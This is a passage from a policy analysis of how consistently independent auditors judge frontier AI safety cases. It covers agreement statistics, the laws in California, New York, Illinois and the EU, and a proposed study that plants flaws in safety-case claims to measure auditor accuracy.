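Shared evidence has a similar effect. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which the reviewer may test a random sample of a company's controls, the specific policies and measures that put its framework into practice. If 3 controls out of 100 have failed and the reviewer tests 20, there is a 51% chance of finding none of the three. A second reviewer who tests the same 20 will agree with the first perfectly but won't raise the chance of finding a failure. One who tests a different 20 raises the chance of finding at least one failure from 49% to 79%, but the two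 reviewers will often report different results.

### Requirements for scores, verdicts and lists of flaws

For numerical scores, a regulator should require audits to report the standard error of measurement, and raise the pass mark to allow for it, rather than set a minimum intraclass correlation, which changes with how much the documents vary. In the earlier example of marks out of 20, one auditor's typical error was about 2.4 marks. If a document must score 4 marks above the real standard to pass, one that falls short of the standard has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a document that truly deserves 3 marks more than the standard would pass only 34% of the time. Averaging the scores of four independent auditors halves the typical error and reduces the extra margin to 2 marks, so the same document passes 79% of the time. A regulator can choose the panel size by deciding how often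 it is willing to turn away a document of that quality.

The level of agreement required on verdicts should depend on the consequences of a wrong verdict, and it will often be too high for anyone to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that two auditors agree on at least 85% of cases, a researcher would need 19 cases in a row without a disagreement. Showing 98% agreement would take 149, far more safety cases than AI developers have written. When the stakes are very high, a regulator therefore cannot ask for proof that single auditors are reliable enough. It can ask for several auditors from different organisations, each of whom gives a verdict before talking to the others, and for a published count of their verdicts. It can also make rejection the default, so that a case passes only if every auditor accepts it or the panel has answered each fatal objection in writing.

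Coverage, the share of flaws that the auditors find together, is a better target than overlap between their lists. Requiring a minimum overlap would do harm, since auditors could meet it by searching in the same places. If two independent auditors' lists overlap by 20%, it would take eight such auditors to find 95% of the flaws, and if they overlap by 33%, it would take five. Agreement matters later, when the auditors judge which flaws on the combined list are fatal, because someone has to act on that judgment.

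Questions of fact need a much higher standard of agreement than any of these. If two auditors disagree after looking at the same page, the question is badly worded and the organiser should rewrite it.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

One objection to requiring any level of agreement is that it will push auditors towards agreeing. Suppose an accreditation body ranked auditors by how often they matched their colleagues. An auditor who found a flaw that everyone else had missed would rank lower for it. In the example of three auditors who each catch half the flaws, 43% of the flaws that the panel catches are found by only one auditor, so the ranking would discourage nearly half of the panel's useful work.

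The danger is realistic, because a similar proposal already exists. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want funders to pay for public reports on the quality of AI audits, and name inter-rater reliability as one of the measures. They also warn that people who have to meet a target tend to optimise for the target rather than for what it was meant to track, and this applies to inter-rater reliability as much as to any other measure.

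Disagreement among auditors protects the public only if their objections reach the people making the decision. A developer that can choose among auditors also benefits from disagreement, just as a cautious panel does. If each auditor independently has a 50% chance of passing an unsound case, a developer that approaches three and publishes only the best result will get a pass 87.5% of the time. Brundage and colleagues want standardised contracts partly to stop this kind of shopping.

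Organisers can preserve useful dissent by measuring agreement without rewarding it. Auditors would record their first opinions privately, the organiser would publish the split and the reasons for it, and nobody's accreditation would depend on being in the majority. An accreditation body could instead test auditors with planted flaws, since finding one is a sign of skill whether or not anyone else finds it. A strict target for agreement is harmless only for questions with checkable answers. It would be harmful for the question that divided the psychiatrists rating AI replies, because their standards differed for reasons that each could defend.

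### What laws and proposals require

None of the main US laws on frontier AI requires two auditors to judge the same safety case or anyone to publish how much auditors agree. Only one requires an audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. An analysis by the California State Assembly says an earlier draft required yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped these audits. A later Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues point out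 that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Courts may therefore have to choose between experts who read the same vague commitment differently.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the text of the state's RAISE Act, and the governor signed it in March 2026, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could satisfy the reporting rule by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. Legislators had originally passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

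The exception is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents and writes a report, signed by the lead auditor, that names the staff involved and explains the methods. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

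The Illinois audit tests whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this kind of compliance review from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. The Illinois auditor does not have to judge adequacy, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. Auditors should agree more easily on compliance than on adequacy, although "substantially" leaves room for opinion, as does the duty to report "material" deviations. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors lack technical standards for testing frontier models, so they design their work differently and their results are hard to compare. Two auditors could therefore both obey the law and reach opposite conclusions.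 The audit provision does not require a second opinion, or disclosure of an earlier auditor whom the developer replaced.

DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress under which the federal government would license independent organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that directs officials to study a similar scheme. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code also provides for independent outside evaluators to test models, with exceptions. Testing a model is a different task from judging the argument that a developer builds on the tests, and the Code does not appear to require two evaluators to do either in parallel.

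Voluntary proposals go further, but they don't set a numerical level of agreement. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company might employ several reviewers, but mainly so that an accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm can fill gaps in each other's expertise. They also show how much agreement depends on preparation. A reviewer can grade a vague commitment directly, which is cheap but "highly open to interpretation", or the company can first translate it into specific controls. To keep a safety case accurate after release, their sample controls include naming two staff members as monitors and reviewing the threat model every quarter. Reviewers would nearly always agree on whether a company has done these things, but they might still disagree about whether the safety case is accurate.

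Brundage and colleagues come closest to requiring agreement. They write that other auditors with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps of an audit and reach similar conclusions, and they suggest that a body overseeing auditors could inspect an audit by having a separate auditor redo it. They don't give a minimum level of agreement for either. Of their four levels of assurance, the third involves several auditors, but a lead auditor may divide the work among specialists. The fourth and highest, which they consider infeasible today, is the only level at which several independently selected teams verify the same company with "no shared dependencies", a condition that directly addresses the problem of common blind spots.

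They estimate that an audit at the second level costs around $1 million or more. Suppose that 5% of safety cases have a fatal flaw and that each auditor independently catches half of these. A second auditor would then catch a flaw that the first had missed in 1.25% of audits, so a second $1 million audit is worth paying for if a missed flaw costs society more than $80 million on average, ignoring delays from false alarms. Illinois counts more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic. On these assumptions, a second audit is worthwhile if a missed flaw has more than an 8% chance of leading to a loss of that size.

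### A reliability study of safety-case audits

Too few safety cases exist for researchers to study only whole ones. They could instead take about 40 claims from published and confidential safety cases, each with its supporting evidence, and have a separate team plant a flaw in half of them, such as an unstated assumption or a test that could not have detected the ability in question. Because the right answers would then be known, the study could measure accuracy as well as agreement. It would also have enough unsound claims to measure agreement on rejections. If only four of the 40 claims were flawed, a single changed verdict could drastically alter the measure of agreement on rejections.

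The auditors should come from separate organisations, since reviewers from one team tend to agree with each other more than with outsiders. Six organisations could supply two auditors each. If six of the twelve auditors judged each claim, including two from the same organisation, the researchers could compare agreement within organisations with agreement between them. For 40 claims, that makes 240 judgements, or 20 for each auditor. At a day per judgement, the audit would take about three times the four person-months that six reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's safety case.

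Before anyone starts, the developer would define its main terms, and the researchers would fix a date after which no new evidence counts. If an auditor puts a question to the developer, every auditor should see the answer, as the teams analysing the ammonia plant did. Each auditor would then work alone and record:

- whether the argument supports the claim
- how likely the claim is to be true, whatever the quality of the argument
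- a list of flaws, with a severity for each
- the piece of evidence that mattered most

The first two items separate judgements that a single verdict would combine. The last would reveal auditors who agree for different reasons. The researchers could also slip in one or two reworded repeats to see how consistent each auditor is. Afterwards the auditors would exchange lists, discuss them and judge again, and the researchers would keep both sets of answers.

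Forty claims would give a rough estimate of agreement, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way if one pair of auditors agreed on 80% of them. Using several pairs would narrow the margin somewhat. The researchers should register their analysis in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for the tests within an audit, and publish every judgement without the auditors' names.

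Judging claims one at a time does not show how an auditor weighs a whole argument, so a smaller second stage would give each of three complete safety cases to three teams. The nine reviews would take 36 person-months, at four per review. They would show whether teams rely on the same claims and whether any team finds a fatal flaw that the others miss, but nine verdicts are far too few for a useful kappa.

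The Illinois audits could supply real cases from 2028. Probably only a handful of companies will qualify, so redoing a randomly chosen part of every audit would produce data each year, while redoing one audit in ten would produce none in most years. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Outside researchers therefore could not obtain them by request, and the state would have to calculate and publish the agreement figures itself.
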